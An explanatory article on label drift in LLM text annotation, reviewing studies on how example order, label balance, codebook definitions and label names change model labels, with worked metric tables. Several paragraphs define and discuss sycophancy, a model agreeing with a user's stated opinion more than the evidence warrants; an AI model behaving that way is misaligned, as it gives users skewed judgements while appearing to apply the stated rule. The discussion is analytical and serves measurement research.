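# Sycophancy and label drift in LLM annotation: how a model's judgement shifts with the examples shown in the prompt

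## How language models label text, and what counts as drift or sycophancy

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection one label from a fixed set, such as whether a news article is about taxes or whether a comment is toxic. Research assistants and paid crowd-workers used to do nearly all of it by hand. Large language models now do much of it, following written instructions in a prompt. A model's label depends on the whole prompt, not just the text being labelled. Some texts get a different label when the prompt contains different examples, the model's earlier answers, a reworded instruction or the user's opinion, even though the texts and the model are the same.

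"Label drift" here means a change in a model's labels when the examples in its prompt change. Machine-learning engineers also use the phrase for a separate problem, a change in the data over time, such as a rising share of toxic comments before an election. Some label drift may be sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user's opinion more than the evidence warrants. Some of it is the model learning what the user wants, which is the purpose of showing examples. Counting changed labels does not distinguish the two.

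### Why people hand this work to models

Using language models to label text took off after Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd-workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They gave the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the same codebook of label definitions and rules they had written for their research assistants, but no worked examples, a set-up called zero-shot. Measured against the assistants' labels, the model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd-workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. This standard was lenient because it left out texts on which two assistants had disagreed. Even so, the model's accuracy on the simplest question, whether a text was relevant, ranged from 59% to 83%.

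Gilardi and colleagues opened a new chat for every tweet so that earlier labels could not influence later ones. They tried several wordings before choosing one, so it is unclear how many labels another wording would have changed. Liu (2026) warns in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* that studies relying on a single selected prompt risk "prompt cherry-picking".

The 2023 model is long obsolete, and the case for using models has become stronger since. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, labelled texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same with identical codebooks. All the models except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

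Outside research, companies use model labels to make decisions, including in content moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026. The company wanted that share above 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta staff that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they act against violating content. Both claims could be true, and an average like Meta's can stay the same even when individual posts change label with the prompt.

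Models also grade other models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal system that checks the output of the company's other models against written policies. In some launches, safety reasoning of this kind used as much as 16% of total compute.

### From a comment to a label

A user comments under a notice about a failed software update, "Nice work, genius. You broke the whole site." A moderator wants to know whether the comment is toxic.

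The codebook has to define "toxic". It might borrow from Perspective API, a service that scores comments for abuse. Its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A usable codebook would also cover awkward cases, such as swearing at nobody in particular or quoting someone else's insult. Suppose this one has no rule about sarcasm.

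The prompt combines the codebook, the comment and the permitted labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work similarly, taking a written policy and the content as their two inputs. A prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are other comments shown with their labels; this is called few-shot prompting. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends including a few demonstrations "to anchor decisions", and *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) notes that a few per label can often raise accuracy.

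A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, give the general version. With only two labels in play it comes down to

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{toxic}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{toxic}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{not}}/T}}$$

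where the two $z$ values are the scores for the two labels and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. If "toxic" scores 0.2 higher than "not toxic" and the temperature is 1, the probability of "toxic" is 0.55.

A threshold turns that number into a label. If the rule is to take the more likely of the two labels, the threshold is 0.5 and the comment counts as toxic. Coral, a comment system that uses Perspective's scores, has a default threshold of 0.8, and at that setting a comment with a score of 0.55 would pass. Many researchers never see the probability and read only the word the model writes.

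Which labels flip depends a good deal on how close a text is to the threshold. Suppose a new demonstration lowers the score difference by 0.4. The genius comment's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and its label changes. With the same change, a plainly abusive comment with a score difference of 3 falls from 0.95 to 0.93 and keeps its label. Flips should therefore be more common among borderline texts, and mostly they are. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models on 64 versions of each prompt, made by switching parts such as the definition or the classification rules on and off. In the studies with the more reliable human coding, two randomly drawn versions for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, disagreed on about 4% of the texts on which all three humans had agreed and about 17% of the texts that had divided them. The labels from Mistral 7B, a small and old model, changed about as much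 on the easy texts as on the divisive ones.

### Measuring how far labels move

Suppose a moderation team has 100 comments and has judged 20 of them toxic. With one prompt, a model also labels 20 toxic, 14 of them correctly. With a second prompt, it changes 10 labels from "not toxic" to "toxic" and 4 the other way, so it now labels 26 toxic, 17 of them correctly. This change looks quite different depending on which of the usual measures is used.

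| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of texts whose label differs between the two prompts | 14% |
| Net shift | Change in the share of texts with a given label, after opposite flips cancel | "Toxic" up 6 points |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of texts with the same label under both prompts | 86% |
| Accuracy | Share of labels that match the reference labels | 88% under each prompt |
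| Weighted F1 | F1 score of each label, averaged in proportion to how common the label is in the reference | 0.88, then 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance | 0.61 between the prompts |

Accuracy has not changed, although one comment in seven has a different label, because seven of the changes corrected an error and seven introduced one. A researcher who checked only accuracy would conclude that the two prompts are interchangeable, but they are not interchangeable for someone who wants to know which users write toxic comments.

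The F1 score of a label is twice the number of times the model used it correctly, divided by the number of times the model used it plus the number of times it occurs in the reference. Under the first prompt that is 28/40, or 0.70, for "toxic" and 148/160, or 0.925, for "not toxic". Weighting these scores by each label's share of the reference, 20% and 80%, gives a weighted F1 of 0.88. Weighted F1 is useful when one label is rare, because a model that labelled every comment "not toxic" would have an accuracy of 80% but a weighted F1 of only 0.71.

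Pairwise agreement between two prompts is one minus the flip rate. Liu averages it over every pair in a set of prompts, which for 20 prompts means 190 pairs. Two prompts can agree often by chance if nearly every item has the same label. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the two prompts produce 200 labels, 46 of them "toxic". Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 0.356, and the observed disagreement is 0.14, so alpha is 1 − 0.14/0.356 = 0.61.

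The correction can be large. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, human coders judged whether passages from interviews with diplomats dealt with commercial issues. The coders agreed on 90% of pairs, but alpha was only 0.37 because few passages dealt with those issues. With 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot, so alpha is best read alongside the raw agreement.

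### One flip, four explanations

Suppose a model labels the genius comment "not toxic" when given a bare prompt. The moderator then adds three demonstrations, two of them sarcastic insults labelled "toxic", and the remark "This one looks toxic to me." The model now labels the comment "toxic". At least four things could explain the change.

The change in label could be random variation, since the bare prompt might have given "toxic" on a second try. At temperature 1 the model samples its label at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so a comment with a 0.55 probability of being labelled toxic gets different labels in two identical runs about half the time. Gilardi and colleagues found 91% agreement between identical runs at temperature 1 and 97% at 0.2. Labels can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024),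 in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, put benchmark questions to five models ten times at temperature 0. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. The cause of this variation remains, though these models are old and the tasks are not annotation.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation between identical requests to the way servers handle traffic. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order gives slightly different scores, and occasionally the model picks a different token when two are nearly tied. In a test with 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts,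 all the same for the first 102 tokens. When the engineers made the calculation independent of traffic, all 1,000 matched. If the model outputs only a one-word label, these differences can affect the label only at that word, but if it writes a page of reasoning first, a change at any of hundreds of tokens could alter the label. That fits Atil and colleagues' finding that longer outputs went with less stable answers.

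The model may also have changed its label because it learned from the demonstrations. Perhaps the codebook didn't cover sarcasm, and the demonstrations showed the model that the moderator had wanted "toxic" all along. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by incomplete definitions from errors in applying them, and here the demonstrations would have completed a definition. Such fixes can have large effects. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with clearer rules and examples, agreement among the three humans rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also moved closer to the humans. A flip rate between the old and new codebooks would count those improvements as instability.

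The flip could instead be arbitrary drift, the part of label drift that comes from features with no bearing on the right answer. The model may have chosen "toxic" because two of the three demonstrations had that label, or because a "toxic" one came last. If the moderator had shuffled the demonstrations, the comment might have stayed "not toxic".

Finally, if the moderator's remark changed the label, this may be sycophancy, meaning that the model gave an unsupported opinion more weight than its evidence warranted and so gave a different answer than it otherwise would have. But the moderator may have written the codebook, in which case the remark is decent evidence of what the rule means. People disagree about how much deference is too much. Learning, arbitrary drift and sycophancy are all forms of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises an answer in light of what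 is in the prompt, and the label alone doesn't show which one took place.

A study's conclusions therefore depend on which conditions it held fixed. Gilardi and colleagues changed nothing between their paired runs, so the comparison measures only random variation. Liu kept the temperature at 0 and the formatting fixed, and varied the phrasing across 20 prompts with the same meaning. The rephrasing added no information about the rule, so learning is unlikely to explain the changed labels, although some server noise remains. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot that uses a model as judge, makes both comparisons. On identical reruns, the judge's labels agreed with a kappa (a chance-corrected measure much like alpha) between 0.90 and 0.95. When the prompt was reworded with the same meaning, kappa was 0.68 for one type of label and 0.72 for the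 other, so most of the drop must come from the wording.

Demonstrations are harder to judge, because they carry both information and accidental features. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) compared a model's ratings of political sentences with those of experts. On average, prompts with five examples moved the model's ratings slightly towards the experts' on social issues and slightly away from them on economic ones. Movement away from the experts is hard to call learning, and even movement towards them may not be. In the 100-comment example, the second prompt caught three more toxic comments but also wrongly flagged three more harmless ones, which is what a blanket lean towards "toxic" would produce. None of these designs compares labels with and without a user's opinion in the prompt, so none of them can show sycophancy.

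## Experiments that change which examples are shown and in what order

A moderator who adds demonstrations to a prompt must choose which comments to show, how many of each label to include, and what order to put them in. Researchers have varied each of these choices while keeping every demonstration correctly labelled. Experiments on order are the easiest to interpret because every version of the prompt contains the same information about the rule. If the model's labels change with the order, the change is probably arbitrary drift. If they change when different examples are shown, the model may instead have learned something about the rule from those examples.

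### Three biases in GPT-3

Much of this research goes back to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could pick up a task from a few examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed it four film-review sentences marked positive or negative and had it classify new ones. They tested ten sets of four examples, each in all 24 possible orders. For the version with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples.

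Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three biases. The first is majority-label bias, in which the model prefers the label that appears most often among the examples. This explains why adding a single example can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, a benchmark that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

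Recency bias, a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, could outweigh the influence of the majority label among the examples. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although half of them were positive. The model also favoured later examples on factual questions. It repeated the answer from the fourth example 16.1 percentage points more often than it should have, compared with 8.5 points for the first.

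Common-token bias is a preference for labels whose names are common words. DBPedia has equal numbers of entries on each topic, yet GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Even without any examples in the prompt, how often the model chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label's name was. Renaming a category could therefore change the results.

These biases mostly pushed the scores of all texts in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many sentences positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. The model could tell positive sentences from negative ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. This is why calibration, which corrects for the preference a prompt creates, can help so much.

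### Does the order still matter?

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found no order of examples that suited every model, which suggests that recency does not fully explain the effect of order. They tried all 24 orders of four examples on four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of GPT-3. One order gave the largest GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7% and the next largest 51.6%. When they ranked the orders by accuracy, the rankings for the small and large GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The pattern of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, had no consistent effect either. With the bad orders, the models gave most texts the same label. Calibration raised accuracy a lot, but the differences between orders remained large.

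On some tasks, accuracy varied less with a larger model. With film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter version. But when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, ran a similar test on 15 newer models, mostly small open ones but also GPT-5-nano. For each task, they took ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. If new examples mainly taught the models something about the task, changing the examples should affect accuracy much more than reordering them, but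 the difference in these tests was small. However, the tasks were standard benchmarks, such as sorting news by topic, where models can learn little from a few examples. Results might differ with an unusual codebook.

A standard deviation of two points can't be compared directly with GPT-3's swing from 54% to 93%, which is a range between extremes. Both teams used AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, so its results allow a fairer comparison. The standard deviation there was 4.8 points for the small GPT-3 and 1.7 for the large one, and it averaged 2.7 across Li and colleagues' models. The set-ups differ somewhat, but it looks as if small models are still sensitive to order and large ones were already less so in 2021. Li and colleagues did not have the budget to test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model.

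They also measured only accuracy. On their 500 test texts, a two-point difference in accuracy is a net difference of ten correct labels, but many more texts than that could have changed label.

One remedy is to try several orders on texts with known labels and keep the best. On classification tasks, the best of 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order tested, and the comparison needed only about 250 labelled texts. However, the chosen order works well only for its own task. When Li and colleagues used the best order for one set of maths problems on another set, it did no better than an average random order.

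Another way to reduce the effect of order is to show many more examples, at least for classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that on classification tasks with many examples, the accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models varied little across five random orders. On reasoning tasks such as number theory, where each example included a worked solution, order mattered more as the number of examples grew. It is unclear which pattern would hold for annotation prompts that give a written reason for each example's label.

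The recency bias seen in GPT-3 also persists, at least in small models. Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that one correct example could outweigh seven mislabelled ones if it came last but had no effect if it came first. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a bias related to common-token bias, in which models favour some labels because of how many tokens their names contain. This could affect even a simple codebook, since "not toxic" is longer than "toxic".

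### How many examples of each label

Newer models than GPT-3 also prefer the more frequent label. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that can process images, giving them a fixed number of medical images with diagnoses and varying only the share of positive cases. The number of test images the models called malignant rose almost linearly with the number of malignant skin lesions among the examples. The effect seems to be weaker in better models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a group of open language models, includes a test much like the one on GPT-3, with four film reviews as examples. The larger models and those trained to follow instructions relied less on the majority label.

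Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, tested whether showing equal numbers of examples for each label helps with rare labels. One of their four datasets sorts tweets into four emotions, and only 9% of the tweets are optimistic. They compared examples drawn at random with the same number split equally among the emotions and shown in random order. With the equal split, the F1 score for optimism rose from 0.57 to 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.50 in Mixtral 8x7B, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

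Some of that gain probably came from showing the model the optimism label at all, rather than from balancing the labels. If 9% of tweets are optimistic, a random set of eight contains no optimistic tweet about half the time. The order of the examples also made a small difference. All three models had their best F1 for optimism when the optimistic examples were grouped at the end, which fits a mild recency bias. Averaged over all four datasets, the best and worst orders differed by 1 to 3 points, but the gap was 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B on a sarcasm dataset.

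Whether a model should follow the balance of labels in the examples depends on how the user picked them. If the moderator draws 20 comments at random and four are toxic, that is evidence that about a fifth of all comments are toxic, and the model should lean slightly towards "not toxic" on borderline comments. If the moderator instead picks ten of each to illustrate the rule, the balance is not evidence of how common toxic comments are. The prompt doesn't distinguish these cases unless it includes how the examples were chosen. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, half the test sentences were positive and half negative, so a lean in either direction would reduce accuracy, though it might help with real data.

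### Which examples to show

A set of examples can mislead a model even when each one is correct. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) used as examples eight of the longest texts with one label and eight of the shortest with the other. They tested five models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, on texts of every length. The models did worse on texts whose length did not match the examples of their label. In moderation, this means a long abusive comment is more likely to get through if all the toxic examples are one-line insults and all the harmless ones are long.

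The models generally began to pick up the pattern at around eight examples, and more examples usually strengthened its effect. On one dataset, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to produce the effect. Among models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more resistant. So although adding examples reduces the effect of order in classification, it can increase the effect of an accidental pattern. Schoch and Ji also trained models on data with a length bias and found that 16 examples with the opposite pattern could counteract it.

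Length predicted the label in the examples, and the models learned that pattern, so this was hardly arbitrary. A user would not have meant to teach the pattern, but nothing in the prompt ruled it out.

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) tested whether models learn most from borderline examples, which show where the line between labels is. They used five datasets of sexist, hateful or offensive posts and estimated each post's difficulty from the labels of individual human annotators. They then gave six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models 20 examples, ten per label. The examples were either the most difficult posts, posts of middling difficulty (which they call "ambiguous") or random posts, and they appeared either with all the harmless posts first or in shuffled order.

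The highest average macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores of the two labels) was 0.683, from ambiguous examples with the harmless ones first. The most difficult examples did almost as well when shuffled, at 0.681. Random examples averaged 0.673 in the grouped order and 0.675 shuffled, so careful selection raised the score by about 0.01. Many of the "ambiguous" examples must have been fairly clear cases, because Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco took posts near the median difficulty, which was close to zero in four of the five datasets.

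These averages include some large swings. On a dataset of offensive tweets, Llama 3 8B scored 0.690 with ambiguous examples in the grouped order and 0.546 when they were shuffled, slightly below its score with no examples. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco suggest that the best order depends on model size, with the smallest models doing better with shuffled examples and mid-sized ones with grouped examples. They appear to have used only one shuffle per dataset, which is weak evidence for such a pattern. They also counted any answer in the wrong format as "harmless", and in one case a model shown no examples gave such answers 84% of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of examples may therefore come from showing the model how to format its answer.

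*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests the effect of adding a single example to the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10, and its judgement counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score. Without an example, its accuracy was 71.7%. An example containing one answer to a different question and its score raised accuracy to 72.4% if the answer was good and 73.8% if it was bad. The margin of error on the baseline was about two points, so the difference between good and bad examples may well be due to chance.

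This example could not have taught the judge what people want, because its score came from the model itself. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as one from the same category. Lail and Markham think the example gave the judge a fixed point on the scale. When they averaged eight scores per answer, accuracy was 81.5% without the example and 81.7% with it, so the example made almost no difference once averaging had removed most of the noise.

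### A longer prompt and a stricter judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, show that accuracy can stay nearly the same while the labels shift in one direction. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 difficult exam questions, then asked ten recent models whether each answer was correct, given the question and the official solution. The base prompt contained a minimal instruction, the short prompt added more detailed instructions and four examples, and the long prompt had rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Each model judged every answer at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The level of effort made almost no difference.

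The paper defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. In the remaining errors, it rejected a correct answer. Multiplying leniency by the total number of errors gives the number of wrong answers accepted, and subtracting that from the total gives the number of correct answers rejected.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Leniency |
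|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

With the long prompt, the judges accepted 81 fewer wrong answers than with the base prompt but rejected 150 additional correct ones. These changes mostly offset each other, so accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Leniency, by contrast, makes the shift look bigger than it was, because it is a share of the errors and errors were rare. Of all verdicts, 2.5% changed from "correct" to "incorrect" between the base and long prompts and 0.6% changed the other way, so about 3% flipped and the net shift was 1.9 points. That is still enough to matter when comparing two models whose scores are two points apart, if the judge's prompt was not the same for both. Flips were much more common among the 47 answers that divided the judges most, where the same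 model gave different verdicts under two prompts 17.5% of the time on average.

The models also reacted differently. For gpt-oss 120b, leniency fell from 64% to 14% while errors only rose from 25 to 29, so the change was almost invisible in its accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 23 errors to 76 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 31 to 78, which anyone checking accuracy would have noticed. The other eight models together made slightly fewer errors with the long prompt than with the base prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly became stricter, and nearly all of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted.

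The study can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the rules that came with them. Under one of those rules, a single critical error makes a whole response incorrect even if the final answer looks plausible. The judge must also check the reasoning after checking the answer. A judge that became stricter after reading these instructions may have been following them.

The reference labels make this harder to settle. For 553 of the 600 answers, the reference was the label given by at least 90% of the 60 judges, each a combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort. The researchers decided the other 47 by hand. About 125 of the 150 additional rejections concerned answers on which the judges were nearly unanimous. In those cases a strict verdict counts as an error because most of the other judges disagreed, but two-thirds of all the judges had a shorter prompt without the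 full set of rules. Some of these "errors" could therefore be correct applications of the long prompt. Checking this would require rereading the disputed answers against the long prompt's rules.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other experiment had a better reference for judging the models' ratings. They asked 15 people to rate the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7 and compared the models' ratings with the average. The typical gap was 0.68 points with the base prompt, 0.64 with the short one and 0.50 with the long one. The gap barely changed for ratings of how positive or negative a sentence was, which people agreed on more. The examples in the toxicity prompts came from sentences rated in the same survey, so they could show the models how these raters used the scale. At least some of the shift in the toxicity ratings probably came from the models learning from the examples as intended,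 although the longer prompts again also had more detailed instructions.

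## Experiments in which the examples contradict the definitions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff could not separate the effect of their examples from the effect of the rules, because their longer prompts added both at once. Most annotation prompts have a similar problem. They give a model up to three indications of the right label, which normally agree: the ordinary meaning of the label's name, the written definition and the labelled examples. Suppose the moderator's codebook now counts sarcastic insults as toxic, and two of the examples are sarcastic insults labelled "toxic". A model that labels the genius comment "toxic" may have applied the definition, copied the label of a similar example or gone by the usual meaning of "toxic", and its accuracy is the same in each case.

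The difference matters when the moderator changes the definition, because a model that never used the old definition may not use the new one either. Researchers therefore write prompts in which names, definitions and examples disagree, and check which the model's labels match. A model's definition adherence is how often its labels match the supplied definition in such a conflict.

### Random labels and flipped labels

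Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, paired example texts with randomly drawn labels and found that performance hardly changed. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, interpret this to mean that the models used the examples to recognise the task and then relied on what they already knew about it. Later studies questioned how general the result was, finding that random labels noticeably lowered performance in prompts with more examples and on some individual tasks, where averaging across tasks had hidden the drop. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels instead of randomising them and found that larger models followed the flipped labels.

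These results are less contradictory than they look, because flipped labels follow a rule and random ones don't. When two equally common labels are assigned at random, half are correct by chance, and a positive text is as likely to be labelled "negative" as a negative text is. Even a model that learned perfectly from examples could learn nothing from these labels and would have to rely on its prior knowledge. The same model should follow flipped labels, because they consistently reverse the usual rule.

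Real labels can also be inconsistent. On subjective tasks such as recognising emotions, models seem to make little use of how the examples match texts to labels. Chochlakis and colleagues suspected that majority voting was part of the cause, because different annotators are in the majority on different texts and the resulting labels may not follow anyone's rule. To test this, they gave models 45 examples labelled either by one annotator or by the majority, and measured how well the models predicted further labels from the same source. The majority labels were among the hardest to predict, ranking on average at the 22nd percentile. But models still did much worse than a small classifier trained for the task, and voting did not explain the whole gap.

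### Moving each definition to another label

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, created conflicts in three political science codebooks. The first is for classifying news reports of protests in the United States, the second is for reports of political violence in Pakistan, and the third is for classifying sentences from party manifestos by policy. Human coders had already labelled all the texts.

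The first experiment used no examples. The original codebook pairs each label $\ell_j$ with a definition $d_j$. The altered codebook pairs $d_j$ with $\ell_{\pi(j)}$, where $\pi$ is a reshuffling that gives every definition a different label. The definition of a march might appear under "rally", for example. If human coders had called a report a march, a model that follows the altered codebook should answer "rally", and a model that relies on the words' usual meanings should answer "march". The researchers counted how often Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave each of these two kinds of answer, another valid label, or no readable label. The table shows averages over ten reshufflings, with 1,000 texts per dataset.

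| Texts | Matched the new definition | Matched the original label | Other label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

On the protest reports, Mistral did no better at following the altered codebook than random guessing among the eight labels, which would match the new definition 12.5% of the time.

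The altered definitions may still have had an effect. Mistral's weighted F1 on the violence reports was about 0.55 with the unaltered codebook. With the altered one, Mistral gave only 21% of the reports their original label. These are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that the altered definitions disrupted Mistral's labelling without making it follow them. On the protest reports, the corresponding figures were 0.64 and 56%, so the definitions may have made little difference there.

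Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, did only somewhat better. In a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one reshuffling, it matched the new definition on 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label on 45% to 57% of the texts.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of texts with the human coders' labels. This improved F1 under the normal codebook on every dataset, but under the altered codebooks both models kept the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often. Definition adherence fell on the protest reports for both models and rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. Fine-tuning on old labels may therefore make a model more accurate under the old codebook but harder to move to a new one.

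### Is a scrambled codebook a fair test?

A person who found the definition of a march under the heading "rally" might well suspect a misprint. None of these studies gave the altered codebooks to human coders, so it is unclear how closely a model should be expected to follow them. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) includes seven tests of whether a model uses a codebook, and some of these are less open to this objection. The paper also supplied the three datasets that Mishra and colleagues used.

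In one check, the researchers added an exclusion rule to the codebook, saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the rule and the sentence are present, so the researchers tested all four combinations and required the right answer on each. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly. The rule is strange, but it doesn't contradict the meaning of any label, so the models can't have failed because they treated a contradiction as a misprint.

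Halterman and Keith also found conflicts that nobody had introduced deliberately. The manifesto codebook excludes education from the category for favouring welfare, yet Mistral-7B answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a statement supporting education funding. It labelled one protest report "rally", a word in the report's first sentence, although the report fitted the definition of a demonstration.

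Another way to avoid contradicting the label names is to remove them. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) did this with political event coding, in which a model labels what one actor did to another. The codebook has 15 labels, and some of the distinctions are fine. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging it as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average macro-F1 of 0.457 with label names alone and 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

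When the researchers replaced the label names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", the models reached a weighted F1 of 0.519 with the full codebook, compared with an accuracy of 0.619 under the normal names. With one example per label and no definitions, the placeholders reduced the score to 0.152. The definitions therefore helped the models considerably when the names were uninformative, although a few original names remained in the codebook and may also have helped.

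Swapping the names among the definitions lowered the score with the full codebook to 0.081. This suggests that the model relied more on the names than on the definitions, but the instructions in the swapped prompts still used the original names. For example, one instruction was to count "protest to request" as PROTEST, and a model that followed it would have lost points. He and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores could come from the familiar meanings of the names or from the contradictory instructions.

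Their test of order is easier to interpret. Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the labels, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625. The order of definitions, like the order of examples, can therefore cause arbitrary drift that accuracy doesn't reveal.

### One report under six prompts

Mishra and colleagues next added examples to the prompt and changed less of the codebook, swapping only two labels per dataset. For the violence reports, these were "assassination" and "terrorism". They retrieved the 20 most similar reports from the training data for each report and showed them as examples. All prompts with examples for a given report used the same 20 texts in the same order, and only the labels on those texts changed.

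Suppose a newspaper reports that gunmen shot a party official outside his home, and the human coders labelled this an assassination. The prompts differ in what their definitions and examples imply about this report. The F1 scores cover all the violence reports in the test set, and the label counted as correct depends on the prompt.

| Prompt | Definitions imply | Examples imply | Correct answer | F1, Mistral-7B | F1, Llama 3.3 70B |
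|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Assassination | Assassination | Assassination | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Swapped definitions, no examples | Terrorism | – | Terrorism | 0.245 | 0.562 |
| Swapped examples, no definitions | – | Terrorism | Assassination | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| Only definitions swapped | Terrorism | Assassination | Terrorism | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| Only examples swapped | Assassination | Terrorism | Assassination | 0.455 | 0.430 |
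| Both swapped | Terrorism | Terrorism | Terrorism | 0.739 | 0.793 |

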